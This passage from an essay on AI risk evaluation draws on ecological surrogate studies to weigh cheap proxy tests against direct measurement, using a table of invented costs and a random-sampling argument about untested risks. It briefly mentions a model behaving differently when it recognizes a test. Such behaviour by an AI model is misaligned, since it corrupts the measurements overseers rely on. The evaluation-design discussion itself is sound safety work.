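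No single company has 30 independent models, so an industry body or a government institute would be better placed to run the check. It could add older models to enlarge the sample, but would then have to adjust for differences in general ability. It could also hold out ten risks instead of one and average the results. This would help, though less than having ten times as many models, because all ten results would come from the same few models.

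### Measuring the most important risks directly

Some ecologists would avoid much of this work by directly measuring the few things that matter most and assuming nothing about the rest. They would still have to choose the right things, understand them and measure them accurately. But anyone who uses a surrogate has to do the same and also show where, when and why the surrogate represents its target. Very few ecological studies have shown this.

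In *A new framework for selecting environmental surrogates*, Lindenmayer, Pierson and colleagues (2015) treat the choice of a surrogate as a trade-off between cost and certainty. Scientists can measure the concentration of a metal in the air directly, but the health of an ecosystem has too many parts to measure, so they need surrogates for it. Lindenmayer and colleagues warn that a cheaper measure may not be worth the loss of certainty when the possible harm is as serious as extinction.

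Their examples show how badly a plausible surrogate can fail. Doctors used irregular heartbeats as a surrogate for the risk of death, but two drugs that reduced irregular heartbeats tripled deaths. River scientists hoped to use mussels to measure metal pollution, but found that the mussels closed up and moved less when metals were present. A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test would spoil a measurement in a similar way.

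For biological weapons, the most direct method available is what the Frontier Model Forum calls a threat simulation. Novices attempt a safe version of the main steps in an attack, some with an AI model and some without, and the evaluators compare their success. A simulation like the laboratory trial with 153 participants takes far more time and expertise than a set of multiple-choice questions. It is still a proxy, because nobody makes a real weapon. Developers can measure some other harms more directly, for example by looking for flattery in real conversations.

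A rough calculation shows when the extra cost is worthwhile. In the example below, which uses invented figures, a direct test costs $2 million and has an 80% chance of detecting a real danger, in which case the developer prevents the harm.

| Possible harm | Chance of the harm after cheaper tests | Expected saving from a direct test | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2% | $16 million | Yes |
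| $1 billion | 0.1% | $0.8 million | No |
| $50 million | 2% | $0.8 million | No |

The saving is the harm multiplied by its probability and by 80%. Direct tests are therefore most valuable for severe risks that cheaper tests predict badly. The calculation leaves out the cost of false alarms, and it measures all harms in money, which makes little sense for a pandemic. An irreversible harm deserves a direct test at a lower probability than the table suggests.

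By this reasoning, developers should measure help with biological weapons directly because the harm could be severe. They should also test coordination among agents directly, since tests of one agent at a time can miss it, although they would have to pay for tests with many agents. The case for testing chemical weapons directly is clearer than OpenAI's use of biological tests implies. Jin and colleagues tested both subjects, so a developer could presumably afford at least chemical knowledge tests. Developers should also test propensity directly wherever possible, because capability scores predict behaviour poorly. For plagiarism and other harms that people can correct, cheap tests and monitoring after release are probably enough.

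Direct measurement still gives the developer no information about the risks it didn't choose. It could get some by spending part of its budget on testing risks drawn at random from a long list. If it tested 20 such risks and the model was dangerous in none of them, it could be 95% confident that the model was dangerous in fewer than 14% of the risks on the list. With 60, the figure would fall to 5%. This conclusion doesn't require any correlation between risks, and a developer can't easily train a model for a test that nobody has drawn yet. But it depends on the tests being accurate, and it gives every risk on the list the same weight, so the 5% that might remain could include the worst risk.
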